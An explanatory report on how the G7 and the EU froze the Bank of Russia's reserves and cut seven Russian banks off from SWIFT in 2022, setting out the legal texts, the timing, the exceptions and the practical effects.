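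Singh's example was a rule to stop American, EU and British banks and companies from selling rubles to the Bank of Russia. That would have kept the bank from supporting the ruble in Western markets, but under that rule alone, the bank could still have moved its deposits to a country outside the coalition and spent them there. Freezing the assets themselves would prevent this. Von der Leyen was blunter at her late-night press conference, saying the EU would "paralyze" the bank's assets, according to The Moscow Times' *West Kicks Russian Banks Off SWIFT, 'Paralyzes' Central Bank Assets* (2022).

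Singh also told reporters that the measure would affect "all" of the $630 billion. That was wrong, because the coalition could not freeze gold in Russian vaults or reserves held in renminbi.

The leaders acted before the legal texts were ready. Waiting would have given custodians clear orders as soon as the Bank of Russia learned of the freeze, and given lawyers time to find gaps. But drafting the texts first would have involved many more people, any of whom might have leaked the plan. Governments would also have had to settle every detail while Yellen's doubts were fresh and before most EU members had consented.

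Announcing the measure first made it harder for any of the leaders to back out. A smaller EU country that objected on Sunday would have been holding up a measure that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy had already promised in public. The broad wording helped too, because governments could agree to stop Russia from using its reserves before they agreed on how to do it. Singh also expected the announcement to affect Russian markets immediately, before any law was in place to support it.

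The announcement was dangerous because it warned the Bank of Russia before anyone had forbidden custodians to follow its orders. This would have been reckless on an ordinary weekday, but it was Saturday night, and the main markets and payment systems were closed. Officials had 33 hours to turn the promise into law before London opened at 7 a.m. on Monday.

### What could have stopped the agreement

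A leak on Friday would have done the most damage, because it was a normal trading day. Payment for bonds sold that day would usually not have arrived until the following week, but the Bank of Russia could have moved its deposits of about $160 billion at once. By then the plan was not well hidden. Trudeau had raised it with the G7 and Draghi with the EU, and Freeland had put it in writing. Outside experts were also discussing the idea, and before the announcement Michael Bernstam of Stanford's Hoover Institution called sanctions on the central bank the only financial measure that might make Moscow stand down. Russia seems to have left the money in place more because it didn't believe the West would freeze it than because the West kept the plan secret.

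A refusal by a single EU government, such as Germany or Italy, would also have prevented the EU from passing its ban and left the largest part of the reserves available to Russia. If the United States had refused instead, the rest of the coalition could still have frozen more of the money, since most of it was held in Europe and in currencies other than the dollar. But the Europeans had offered to follow Washington, and there is no account of them offering to go first.

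Yellen's review might have taken longer. A few days would have been quick for a decision of this size, but US officials expected Russian money to rush out of Western institutions on Monday morning. The coalition was lucky that Russia invaded on a Thursday, because the weekend came just as the leaders were ready to decide. If Russia had invaded on a Monday, they would have had to decide with markets open, or wait.

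Some outsiders worried about how Russia would react. The United States had never frozen the central bank reserves of a country with nuclear weapons, and Mark Weisbrot, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, warned that the situation needed to be de-escalated. This serious objection hardly figures in the insiders' accounts of the weekend, which are mostly about the dollar and the risk of a leak.

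### Who drove it

The Politico profile *Round 2* (Taylor-Vaisey, 2024) makes the strongest claim for one person's role, saying that Freeland "convinced the West" to freeze the assets. Other accounts divide the credit differently, and journalists tend to give it to the side their sources came from.

| Account | Main sources | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Scherer and Nickel | Canadian government officials | Freeland, in "a key role" |
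| Financial Times | EU, US and other Western officials | Washington for the sanctions push; Freeland and Draghi for advancing the freeze |
| Boak | Two senior US officials | The Biden administration, which held the idea back until the invasion |
| Fishman | Interviews, many with Americans | Singh, with Draghi's help |

Britain also pushed for the toughest sanctions, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site, which cites Politico. Yet the Financial Times reports that the last-minute talks left British Treasury officials scrambling to finish the details that weekend. Britain may well have wanted the freeze without knowing it would come so soon.

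Several people probably had the idea independently. A few Americans had discussed it before Tkachenko suggested it to Freeland on Tuesday. Freeland was arguably the first to put it in writing to another government, and her paper may have strengthened Singh's position. The White House declined to comment on her role, and when Singh listed the leaders behind the decision on Saturday evening, he left out Canada.

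But Taylor-Vaisey's version overstates Freeland's role. The hard part was getting governments with much more at stake than Canada to agree, and Draghi did more than Freeland to achieve this. Freeland's paper reached the US Treasury on Thursday, but Yellen still had doubts on Saturday.

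## Turning the agreement into law before markets opened

When the leaders published their statement late on Saturday 26 February, no bank or depository was yet legally required to refuse an order from the Bank of Russia. Governments had to impose that requirement before business resumed on Monday. The EU's members agreed their text in Brussels at 3:30 a.m. on Monday, 28 and a half hours after the statement. The American ban came on Monday, about five hours after London's markets opened, and the British ban came on Tuesday afternoon. Each government added to a law or order it already had.

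| | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Regulation 2022/334 | Directive 4 | Statutory instrument 2022/205 |
| Added to | Regulation 833/2014 | Executive Order 14024 (April 2021) | Russia sanctions regulations of 2019 |
| Legal base | Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 |
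| Adopted by | The 27 governments, in the Council | The director of OFAC | A Foreign Office minister |
| Prohibits | Transactions related to managing the bank's reserves and assets | Any transaction involving the bank | Financial services for managing the bank's reserves and assets |
| In force | On publication, in the night to 28 February | At once, on the morning of 28 February | 5 p.m. on 1 March |

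### Three paragraphs in Brussels

The EU imposes sanctions in two steps, according to *The role of Central Banks in the European Union regarding EU Sanctions* (2025) by Ahari, a lawyer at Austria's central bank. The governments, acting as the Council, first adopt a foreign policy decision, which needs unanimity. They then adopt a regulation, which binds people and companies throughout the EU without national laws to implement it. The treaty requires only a qualified majority for the regulation, but governments normally adopt both together, so in practice it needs unanimity too. The European Parliament has no vote, and the Council did not formally consult the European Central Bank.

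Mayer Brown's *EU Adopts Two New Sanctions Packages* (2022), a law firm's briefing, records that officials were still finalising the legal texts after the EU had announced its measures, and expected to publish them "in the following hours". The result, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), takes up three pages of the EU's Official Journal. Most of it closes EU airspace to Russian aircraft. The freeze needed only three short paragraphs:

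- Paragraph 4 prohibits "transactions related to the management of reserves as well as of assets" of the Bank of Russia, including transactions with anyone acting for it.
- Paragraph 5 lets a national authority authorise a transaction that is "strictly necessary" for the financial stability of the EU or of its own country.
- Paragraph 6 requires that country to tell the other members and the Commission at once that it intends to do so.

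The regulation appeared in the Official Journal overnight into Monday, according to Trend's *EU approves decision to freeze assets of Russia's Central Bank*, and took effect the same day.

The text shows some signs of haste. Its preamble describes a ban on "any transactions" with the Bank of Russia, which is wider than the ban in paragraph 4. The text also omits Russia's National Wealth Fund, the state's savings from oil and gas, which the American and British texts both name. The EU added the fund on 9 March. The new wording lists the fund as an example of a body acting for the Bank of Russia, so the EU may have seen the change as a clarification. But for nine days, a custodian that released the fund's money could have argued that the ban did not cover the fund.

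### A directive in Washington

The United States could act under an existing order, which President Biden had signed in April 2021. It declared a national emergency over Russian election interference, cyberattacks and other conduct, and authorised sanctions on parts of the Russian state. OFAC used this authority on 28 February, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. After consulting the State Department, OFAC's director, Andrea Gacki, determined that the Bank of Russia, the National Wealth Fund and the finance ministry were agencies of the Russian government. She then prohibited Americans from engaging in "any transaction involving" them, including transfers of assets and foreign exchange deals.

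At 7:04 a.m., officials told reporters that Directive 4 would apply immediately because they wanted it in place before American markets opened. Two directives OFAC had issued against Russian banks and companies the previous Thursday gave everyone until 26 March to adjust. The same delay would have given the Bank of Russia a month to empty its accounts. OFAC posted Directive 4 on its website, and the Federal Register did not print it until 31 May.

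On the call, an official claimed that the directive prohibited dollar transactions with the Bank of Russia "by anyone", anywhere in the world. The directive binds only "United States persons". The US Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) more accurately says that the ban immobilises assets in the United States or held by US persons abroad. This difference mattered because Russia held most of its dollars outside the United States. A foreign bank usually needs an American bank to send dollars to another bank, so the directive could stop most such payments. It could not directly forbid a foreign bank to move dollars between two accounts on its own books, so Washington needed other governments to pass their own bans to stop those transfers.

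### London and the other capitals

When London markets opened at 7 a.m. on Monday, British Treasury officials had only an announcement ready after their weekend of work. In the UK government's *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions Targeted at the Central Bank*, the Chancellor announced an "intention" to ban transactions with the Bank of Russia, and the governor of the Bank of England welcomed it. The ban is in *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022*, which a minister signed at 11:30 a.m. on Tuesday and laid before Parliament at 4 p.m. It took effect at 5 p.m., 34 hours after London opened on Monday.

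The delay most likely came from the amount of drafting. The government was writing several other Russia measures at the same time, and signed one of them, the UK government's *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2022* (2022), at 8:10 p.m. on Monday. Parliament did not cause the delay, because the government used a procedure that lets a sanction take effect first and gives both Houses 28 days to approve it. Both had approved it by 24 March, according to the UK Parliament's *Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* (2022). Consultation did not cause it either, since the law required none, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations* (2022).

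The delay was probably less dangerous than it looks. A British bank that received a large order from Moscow on Monday would have known that the finance minister and the central bank wanted to stop such transactions, and that a law was coming. Few banks would have hurried to carry out the order. But until Tuesday evening, a bank that refused a client's instruction would have done so without a British law requiring it.

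Japan and Switzerland confirmed on Monday that they would follow, Exante Data reported. On a White House call with reporters, one official listed Japan and Canada among the countries acting with the United States that day, but a second official still "expected" the remaining G7 members to take similar steps. A reporter asked whether the Swiss government and the Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based bank for central banks, were taking part. The official replied only that the dollar ban would also apply to international institutions and foreign countries. Ahari lists Canada, Japan and Switzerland among the countries that later adopted their own bans.

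Governments acted before markets opened in the EU and New York, but not before they opened in Asia. Tokyo's markets had been open for more than two hours when EU governments agreed on their text. The Bank of Russia held about $36 billion in yen, and Japan had not signed Saturday's statement. The money was still there early on Monday mainly because Japanese institutions were cautious or because the Bank of Russia had not managed to move it.

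### Why amending was quicker

The EU added three paragraphs to Regulation 833/2014, which dated from Russia's first attack on Ukraine, instead of writing a new sanctions law. The regulation already defined its terms, specified whom it bound, named the authorities that enforced it and provided for exceptions. A new law would have needed all of these provisions, and 27 governments would have had to agree on them that Sunday and have them translated into 24 languages.

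Early on 24 February, the EU published a ban on new loans to the Russian government and the Bank of Russia, and on trade in securities they issued after 9 March, according to Interfax's *EU restricts operations with Russian government, CBR securities* (2022). The EU then added the freeze to the article restricting these securities, as paragraphs 4 to 6.

Officials had also had practice at making sanctions law quickly that week. On 24 February the Commission sent governments the *Joint Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (Council of the European Union, 2022), and the package it belonged to was in the Official Journal the next day. A notice from the Council of the European Union (2022) shows that on 1 March governments opened and completed a written vote on another amendment, with all delegations in favour by 9 p.m. The reserve ban was unusual because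 governments had agreed to something so drastic, but its speed was not unusual for that week.

OFAC also had an existing measure to build on. A directive of April 2021 had named the Bank of Russia, the wealth fund and the finance ministry, and barred American financial institutions from lending to them or buying their new bonds. OFAC tightened that directive on 22 February. For Directive 4, it could reuse the legal finding about the three bodies and replace the list of forbidden activities with a single 47-word prohibition.

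The British text was the longest. Besides writing the ban, its drafters had to amend five other provisions of the 2019 regulations, including those on licences and on the power to demand information. This was much less work than writing a new law, but it may help explain why Britain finished last.

The coalition needed a ban by Monday, so amending the EU's 2014 sanctions was worth doing even though they lapsed unless all members regularly agreed to renew them. For years, a single government could therefore have ended the freeze. The EU removed this risk only in December 2025, when it made the freeze indefinite by majority vote (The Moscow Times, 2026).

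### Why a transaction ban and not full blocking

The United States banned transactions with the Bank of Russia but did not put it on its main sanctions list. White & Case's *US Expands Sanctions to Include Russia's Central Bank and Direct Investment Fund* (2022) explains that listing blocks all of an organisation's property under US jurisdiction and automatically blocks any company of which listed persons own half or more. Directive 4 prohibits dealings with the three bodies it names but does not extend to companies they own.

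OFAC could have gone further, since it fully blocked another state investment fund the same day. It likely held back partly because the Russian state owns so many companies. The finance ministry, for example, held the state's majority stake in Sberbank. The United States had cut Sberbank off from dollar payments on 24 February but, unlike with VTB, had deliberately not blocked it. Fully blocking the finance ministry would probably have blocked Sberbank as well.

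The EU faced much the same choice, and it banned transactions rather than listing the Bank of Russia under a second regulation from 2014. That regulation freezes the assets of named people and organisations and of companies they own or control, and forbids anyone to make funds available to them. Von der Leyen had hinted at the transaction ban on Saturday, when she said the measure would "freeze its transactions", according to The Moscow Times (2022). Ahari considers the ban's practical effect the same as that of an asset freeze.

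The legal argument for such a ban is that state immunity protects a central bank's property from foreign courts, but not from foreign governments and legislatures. Ahari accepts this but finds it paradoxical that the same result can be lawful or unlawful depending on who orders it. He cites another lawyer, van der Horst, who argues that immunity also covers government orders. If van der Horst is right, changing the form of the order would not have avoided the immunity problem.

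The British rules made it a crime to "provide" certain financial services to the Bank of Russia, but White & Case's *New UK sanctions target Russian Central Bank and Shipping* (2022) noted that it was unclear whether ending a service counted as providing one. The Treasury had issued licences to wind down business with other sanctioned clients, but not with the Bank of Russia. A bank with an unfinished currency trade on Tuesday evening therefore could not be sure that closing the trade was legal.

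### Exceptions for banks and energy

The Bank of Russia was a large customer, with about $160 billion in deposits alone. If all trades with it stopped overnight, a bank that was relying on one of them could run short of cash or securities. The EU's exception for financial stability let governments deal with this without asking all 27 members to agree. The exception could be abused, because the other members had a right to be told but no veto. The EU tried to limit this by extending its ban on circumvention to anyone who knowingly misused the exception.

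Britain allowed more exceptions. Its Treasury could license transactions to protect the financial system, to keep an individual supervised firm sound, to deliver humanitarian aid, to let regulators do their work, or "to deal with an extraordinary situation". The last ground could cover almost anything, perhaps because the drafters had no time to work out what could go wrong.

The American exception was for energy. OFAC already had a licence that let banks process energy payments involving certain sanctioned Russian institutions. When it issued Directive 4, it also issued a new version of the licence, General License 8A, which covered the Bank of Russia as well and ran until 24 June. An official said this would prevent price spikes "that would only pad the pockets of President Putin". The argument was reasonable, because Russia could earn more from selling less oil if the price rose enough.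 But the exception also meant that foreign currency would keep flowing into Russia, and the coalition could not freeze money that Russia had yet to earn.

The official added that banks would need time to separate energy payments from other payments, and that this would disrupt the Russian economy further. So Washington did not expect the exception to work smoothly, or entirely want it to. The EU text has no energy exception and probably needed none, because it covers only the management of the Bank of Russia's reserves and assets, which does not include ordinary payments for gas.

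### What a custodian does when the order arrives

Custodians first had to find the accounts subject to the bans. They knew which ones were in the Bank of Russia's name, but the bans also covered anyone acting for the bank, so they had to look for accounts that others ran on its behalf. The EU regulation gave no grace period, so staff at a depository such as Euroclear had to finish this search before processing Monday's first instructions.

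The custodian then stops carrying out orders on those accounts. In March 2022, for example, Euroclear restricted the account of another Russian client, the country's securities depository, and stopped executing any of its instructions to move securities or money, according to Interfax's *Euroclear restricts transactions on NSD account* (2022). It also refused instructions on corporate actions, which are events such as share offers that require a security's owner to make a choice.

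The Bank of Russia could still find a buyer for a bond in, say, Dubai, but the buyer would not get the bond, because only the custodian could transfer it. An American official said of the funds on Monday morning that "they are stuck in that institution".

Euroclear could still collect interest and repayments on the Bank of Russia's bonds. When Russia retaliated, the Russian depository stopped processing even interest payments and redemptions on Euroclear's accounts, according to Markets Media's *Euroclear Accounts Blocked by Russian Depository* (2022).

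### Orders placed over the weekend

The Bank of Russia had more than a day's warning, and an EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had started placing orders. A custodian can receive an order on a Sunday but usually cannot complete it until payment and settlement systems open on Monday morning. The official said the measures had to be ready by then so that banks would not process the trades.

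Acting before markets opened worked for assets at EU institutions, as long as the custodians applied the new regulation at once. The freeze was weaker in places where business began before any local ban, such as London and Tokyo, and at foreign banks outside the EU that held dollars.

There is no published estimate of how much the Bank of Russia got out that weekend. The few figures that exist measure other things:

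- The bank sold $1 billion of foreign currency on 24 February to support the ruble and a smaller amount afterwards, according to Central Banking's *Sanctions prevent Bank of Russia FX interventions*. Nabiullina said that it sold none on Monday because of the restrictions.
- Three Western companies flew more than $12 billion in banknotes to Russia just before the invasion, as OCCRP's *Western Banks Sent Billions in Cash to Russia* (2025) found from trade data. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, links the shipments to wealthy Russians rather than to the reserves.
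- The $72–93 billion that New Lines Institute could not locate is at most a very loose upper limit, since the money need not have left that weekend, or at all.

Russia probably moved little money out of reach that weekend. The main systems were closed, and officials described the attempts in detail, which they would have had little reason to do if they knew that large sums had got out. But they would also have had little reason to admit a failure, and only the custodians and governments can check.

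### Finding out where the money was

Singh had said on Saturday, in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022), that the measure would cover all of Russia's reserves. Others soon gave much lower figures. Air Freight News' *Central Bank sanctions halt Russia's ruble intervention* quotes figures of at least half from the EU's top diplomat and 40% to 50% from the Institute of International Finance. The Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises the US Congress, still had only the shares from June 2021 to rely on in its paper of 4 March. In April the Financial Times was still citing a research group's estimate of around two thirds.

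Governments could impose the ban without knowing where the money was, since each institution only had to know whether the Bank of Russia was its client. But without reports from the institutions, governments could not easily check that all of them had obeyed, or tell whether a low total of frozen assets meant that money had been moved out or had never been there.

France's finance minister said in March 2022 that the country had frozen €22 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, according to Retail Banker International's *France freezes Russian c.bank's assets*. But the EU did not require institutions to report what they held for the bank until 25 February 2023, almost a year after the freeze. The US requirement came later, in OFAC's *Directive 4 (as amended) under Executive Order 14024*, issued on 19 May 2023, which made holders report the value and location of the property by 18 June.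 According to the Federal Register notice, the prohibitions did not change.

The delay was partly a result of choosing a transaction ban. American rules require anyone holding fully blocked property to report it, but the original Directive 4 did not require such reports. But OFAC or the EU could have added a reporting requirement in the first weeks, when they were constantly amending their sanctions.

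By mid-2023 a Council paper, which Ahari cites, put the EU's share at about €200 billion, more than half of it in cash and deposits. The new reporting duties were less useful for finding out what had happened in February 2022. They applied to institutions that still held Russian assets, so a bank that had let the money be withdrawn that weekend did not have to report it.

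## Cutting seven banks off from SWIFT

Before the war, politicians and journalists discussed removing Russia from SWIFT more than any other financial sanction. The leaders promised it in the same statement as the action against the Bank of Russia, but the banks they chose stayed connected until 12 March, twelve days after the EU froze the reserves. Governments needed two of those days to agree on which banks to remove, and the EU deliberately allowed the other ten before the removal took effect.

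### The Iranian precedent

SWIFT is owned by the banks that use it, but as a cooperative under Belgian law it has to obey EU regulations. The EU used this power against Iran on 15 March 2012, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited the supply of "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian banks already on the EU's sanctions list. The same day, Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect them at 4 p.m. GMT on 17 March. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". The measure affected about 30 banks, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

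In 2022 the EU reused the legal wording from Iran's case almost unchanged. That case had also shown that SWIFT could remove a group of banks within two days. On the White House call of 26 February, a US official described the plan for Russia as "the Iran model", meaning that the EU would disconnect banks already under sanctions and leave Russia's other banks connected.

The SWIFT ban on Iranian banks applied to every bank on an existing list, so governments did not have to choose among them. In 2022 they had to decide which Russian banks to cut off, at a time when about 40% of the EU's gas came from Russia.

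### Germany and Italy hold out

In September 2021, the European Parliament asked the EU to consider excluding Russia from SWIFT (Stamegna and Boehm 2022, *Russia's war on Ukraine*). In January 2022, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Western governments had dropped the idea. According to DW, the newspaper's sources feared that a cut-off would destabilise financial markets and encourage the growth of payment systems that Western countries could not oversee. The ruble rose on the news. The White House denied the report, and a German official told Reuters that nothing had been decided.

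The report was roughly right about the opening round of sanctions. At a White House briefing six days before the invasion, Singh said that a SWIFT cutoff would probably not be in the first package (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, 2022). He said the allies were ready to take other severe measures that "don't have the same spillover effects".

The invasion did not change this immediately. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted the Brussels summit on 24 February to adopt the sanctions officials had prepared and leave removal from SWIFT for later, according to Civil Today's *Scholz opposes inclusion of SWIFT in Russia sanctions for now* (2022). Italy and Hungary were also against it, and Meyer (2022), in *Anger explodes at Germany, Italy, and Hungary over Europe's failure*, describes widespread fury at all three. President Biden said that removing Russia was "not the position that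 the rest of Europe wishes to take", Daily Sabah reported. On 25 February, German Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock was still warning on television that removal could harm German energy supplies, according to S&P Global (2022).

The opponents gave way the next day. Cyprus said early on Saturday that it would not block the move, and Ukraine's foreign minister said his Italian counterpart had promised him Italy's support, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Close To 'Financial Nuclear Weapon' Sanction of SWIFT Severance*. Greece also dropped its opposition, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said he would not block any sanctions. Germany then changed its position, as Cyprus Mail's *Germany softens stance on curbing Russian access to SWIFT* (2022) reported. Baerbock and Economy Minister Robert Habeck asked for "a targeted and functional restriction of SWIFT" that would limit the collateral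 damage.

Because of that condition, the leaders' statement that evening promised to remove only "selected" banks, and everyone understood that energy payments had to continue. Months of public argument had given each government time to work out how a SWIFT ban would hurt it. By contrast, most of them first heard of the reserve freeze in the middle of the crisis, and it did not threaten their gas supplies.

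### Marking payments or picking banks

On Saturday evening officials still had two ways to protect energy payments. The official on the White House call told reporters that the administration was working "around the clock" with SWIFT to find out whether its messages marked energy payments as such. If they did, governments could exempt those payments. If not, they could keep the banks that handled most of the energy money connected to SWIFT.

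Marking energy payments would have allowed a much harsher sanction, because the coalition could have cut even Russia's largest bank off from SWIFT and still paid for gas. It would also have given banks an obvious way to cheat, by labelling other payments as energy.

By Wednesday 2 March the EU had given up on exempting energy payments. SWIFT could not distinguish between types of payment, a senior EU official said in Reuters' *EU excludes seven Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022). *Payment technocrats have crippled EU's ability to impose biting sanctions on Russia*, from the European think tank IREF, disputes this and argues that SWIFT's older message format could have supported a "safe corridor" for energy. Under IREF's scheme, the payers' banks would have checked each payment against a list of approved purposes, a system it compares to the exchange controls European countries once had. Even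 if the official overstated the technical obstacle, there was a real practical one, because banks across the EU would have had to set up these checks within days.

Governments therefore picked banks. They chose these seven:

- VTB, the second-largest bank in Russia
- Bank Otkritie
- Novikombank
- Promsvyazbank
- Bank Rossiya
- Sovcombank
- VEB, the state development bank

The EU official said that the choice depended on the banks' connections to the Russian state and the war effort. The European Commission's press release *Ukraine* (2022) gives a different reason, that the EU and other G7 countries had already sanctioned the banks. Both descriptions also fit Sberbank, which was majority state-owned and had been under American sanctions since 24 February. Governments spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, the third-largest bank, because these two handled most payments for Russian oil and gas.

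*These are the 7 Russian banks banned from SWIFT* (Liboreiro, 2022) reports that over half of the member states wanted to remove both banks anyway. Some governments objected, and the list needed unanimous approval. Those governments had a serious argument, because without a way to pay for Russian gas, their countries might have lost it in winter with only partial replacements arranged.

The two spared banks could help Russia get around the reserve freeze. Lev Menand of Columbia Law School explained the mechanism to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. European buyers paid for energy in euros and dollars through Russian banks, which sold that money for rubles. These sales supported the ruble much as the Bank of Russia would have done with its reserves. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, put the EU's payments for Russian oil and gas at about €800 million a day. At that rate, the payments would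 equal the frozen reserves in about a year.

### From regulation to disconnection

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) added the ban, a single sentence, to the 2014 sanctions regulation that also contained the reserve freeze. From 12 March, it forbade anyone to provide financial messaging services to the seven banks or to any company in Russia majority-owned by them. The ban had no exceptions, so national authorities could not let a listed bank send even a humanitarian payment through SWIFT. It did not cover subsidiaries outside Russia.

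The same regulation banned supplying euro banknotes to anyone in Russia, including the Bank of Russia, apart from cash for travellers and diplomats. Without the ban, Russia could have imported some foreign currency as physical cash.

Disconnecting the banks took four steps:

1. National diplomats in Brussels approved the list late on Tuesday 1 March, Argus Media reported.
2. The EU published the regulation the next day.
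3. SWIFT prepared the disconnection. It had said on Tuesday that it would act once it received legal instructions, according to Interfax (2022).
4. On Saturday 12 March it disconnected the seven banks and their Russian subsidiaries, as Swift (2022) confirmed.

American officials had told reporters that SWIFT's board would have to vote. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) notes that the board met, but that SWIFT has not published the minutes. The vote was almost certainly a formality, because the regulation bound SWIFT directly.

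The European Commission said the ten-day transition was for "SWIFT and other operators" and would soften the effects on EU businesses and markets. SWIFT probably needed little of that time, since it had removed the Iranian banks in two days. The transition was more useful to its customers, because a European bank could finish pending payments with VTB and an exporter could ask a Russian buyer to pay from an account at another bank.

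Russian banks and their clients had the same ten days to complete payments, agree on other ways to exchange instructions with foreign banks, or move accounts to a bank that was still connected. Niclas Poitiers, a researcher at Bruegel, told Liboreiro that clients could get around the ban simply by switching banks, and called it "a half-hearted measure". The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *EU Financial Sanctions on Russia's Banking Sector* also predicted that, after a few turbulent weeks, Russian companies would be able to carry out most of their transactions with the EU through other banks.

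A ten-day warning would have ruined the reserve freeze, but it did less harm here because a bank cannot move its SWIFT connection to safety as it can move money. The United States had also frozen VTB's assets two weeks before the cutoff, so the delay did not free that money. The main drawback was that the banks' clients had time to leave in an orderly way, though even without the warning they could have moved to Sberbank, which was still connected.

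### How much the cut added

The SWIFT ban covered a much smaller part of Russian banking than the sanctions already in force.

| Measure | Share of Russian banking | Account |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT ban, not counting VEB | 25% | Liboreiro |
| US sanctions on Sberbank and VTB | More than half | White House |
| US sanctions on the ten largest institutions | Nearly 80% | White House |
| The EU's measures taken together | 70–80% | Liboreiro |

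VTB probably accounted for about two thirds of the seven banks' 25% share of Russian bank assets. It had assets of 18.59 trillion rubles, about half as much as Sberbank, which held a third of the total.

The shares do not show how severely each measure affected the banks. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022) on 24 February, Singh gave one figure for Sberbank and VTB together, although the United States froze only VTB's assets. Some other large institutions faced only limits on raising money.

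All seven banks on the SWIFT list were already on Western asset-freeze lists, according to US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022). An American bank that received a payment instruction from VTB had to refuse it whether or not it came through SWIFT, so the SWIFT ban added almost nothing for such payments.

The SWIFT cutoff added more where no blocking sanction applied. The regulation's preamble says that the EU "or" partner countries had already sanctioned the banks, which suggests that some of them could still do some business in the EU. Banks in Asia did not have to follow Western asset freezes. The US official on the White House call expected that they would have to deal with a disconnected bank by telephone or fax, and that most would give up. An EU official was less convinced, and told Argus Media that people in finance "still know what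 faxes look like".

The ban also affected payments inside Russia, because SWIFT carried about 70% of transfers between Russian banks. SWIFT was easiest for Russia to replace for these domestic transfers. Stamegna and Boehm note that the Bank of Russia had run its own messaging system, SPFS, since 2014, and that SPFS had around 400 users. Few foreign banks used it, so it helped much less with payments abroad.

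*Designing a rational sanctioning strategy*, a paper from the Frankfurt financial research institute SAFE, considers SWIFT exclusion "less impactful than often believed", though a strong signal of EU unity. It prefers blocking correspondent banking, in which banks hold accounts with one another to make payments across borders. A bank cut off from SWIFT can use a slower messaging service, but it cannot pay out dollars if no bank will hold a dollar account for it. The paper suggests that blocking correspondent banking would work best with secondary sanctions, which punish banks in other countries for helping.

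Sberbank was still on SWIFT when depositors began a run on its European subsidiary, a few days after Washington cut it off from dollar payments. The European Central Bank judged that the subsidiary was likely to fail and ordered it to close. The invasion itself and fear of further sanctions must have contributed, so the run can't be attributed to the dollar sanctions alone, but a SWIFT connection clearly did not protect the bank. Biden was probably right when he said on 24 February that the American bank sanctions "exceed SWIFT", although he was explaining why the allies had left SWIFT out of the sanctions and had good reason to play it down.

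### Later removals

SWIFT disconnected three Belarusian banks on 20 March 2022, under a regulation adopted eleven days earlier. The European Commission had said that it could add Russian banks "at short notice". It did not propose removing Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and the Russian Agricultural Bank until 4 May, according to Cyprus Mail's *Disconnecting Russia's banks* (2022). The regulation followed on 3 June, and SWIFT disconnected the three banks on 14 June, more than three months after the first Russian banks. The list still did not include Gazprombank, which the United States barred from new energy deals through the American financial system only in late 2024.

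The EU has since made more use of bans on any business with a Russian bank, including business arranged by fax. By April 2026 it had shut 70 banks out of its market in this way, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). EU governments agreed in July to add 32 more, according to B.T.'s *EU-landene er enige om 21. sanktionspakke mod Rusland* (2026). That month the EU also announced a freeze on the assets of 94 Russian banks and financial institutions, according to Dunya News' *EU imposes fresh sanctions on Russia, targets 94 banks and financial institutions* (2026).

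On 23 November 2026 von der Leyen proposed a ban on business with about 60 banks and said all of them would lose access to SWIFT, according to Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Dozens of Russian banks were apparently still connected nearly five years after the leaders first promised to remove "selected" banks.

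## How fast the coalition acted, by several measures

Accounts of how quickly the coalition acted range from two days to several months, mostly because they measure between different events. Fishman counts two days from the invasion to the leaders' statement. The Financial Times describes 72 hours of intensive diplomacy. The US officials who announced the American ban spoke of months of planning.

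### The first five days in one time zone

The table gives the time of each event in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In February, London is on UTC, Brussels is one hour ahead, Kyiv two, and Tokyo nine. Washington is five hours behind.

| Event | Local time | UTC | Hours after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia attacks | About 5 a.m. Thursday, Kyiv | 24 Feb, 03:00 | 0 |
| Leaders' statement | 5 p.m. Saturday, Washington | 26 Feb, 22:00 | 67 |
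| Tokyo's markets open | 9 a.m. Monday | 28 Feb, 00:00 | 93 |
| EU governments agree their text | 3:30 a.m. Monday, Brussels | 28 Feb, 02:30 | 95.5 |
| London's markets open | 7 a.m. Monday | 28 Feb, 07:00 | 100 |
| US announces its ban | 7:30 a.m. Monday, Washington | 28 Feb, 12:30 | 105.5 |
| British ban takes effect | 5 p.m. Tuesday, London | 1 March, 17:00 | 134 |

For the leaders' statement, for example, it is 48 hours from 03:00 on Thursday to 03:00 on Saturday, and another 19 to 22:00.

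The starting time of 03:00 is approximate. Coffee or Die (2022), an American online magazine, gives the time of the attack only as "early Thursday morning local time". An error of half an hour would change every total in the table by the same amount.

Togetter (2022), a Japanese site that collects social media posts, preserves White House messages about the decision stamped 7:57 a.m. on Sunday in Japan, or 22:57 UTC on Saturday. That is just under 68 hours after the invasion began, though the statement announcing the decision may well have come a little earlier.

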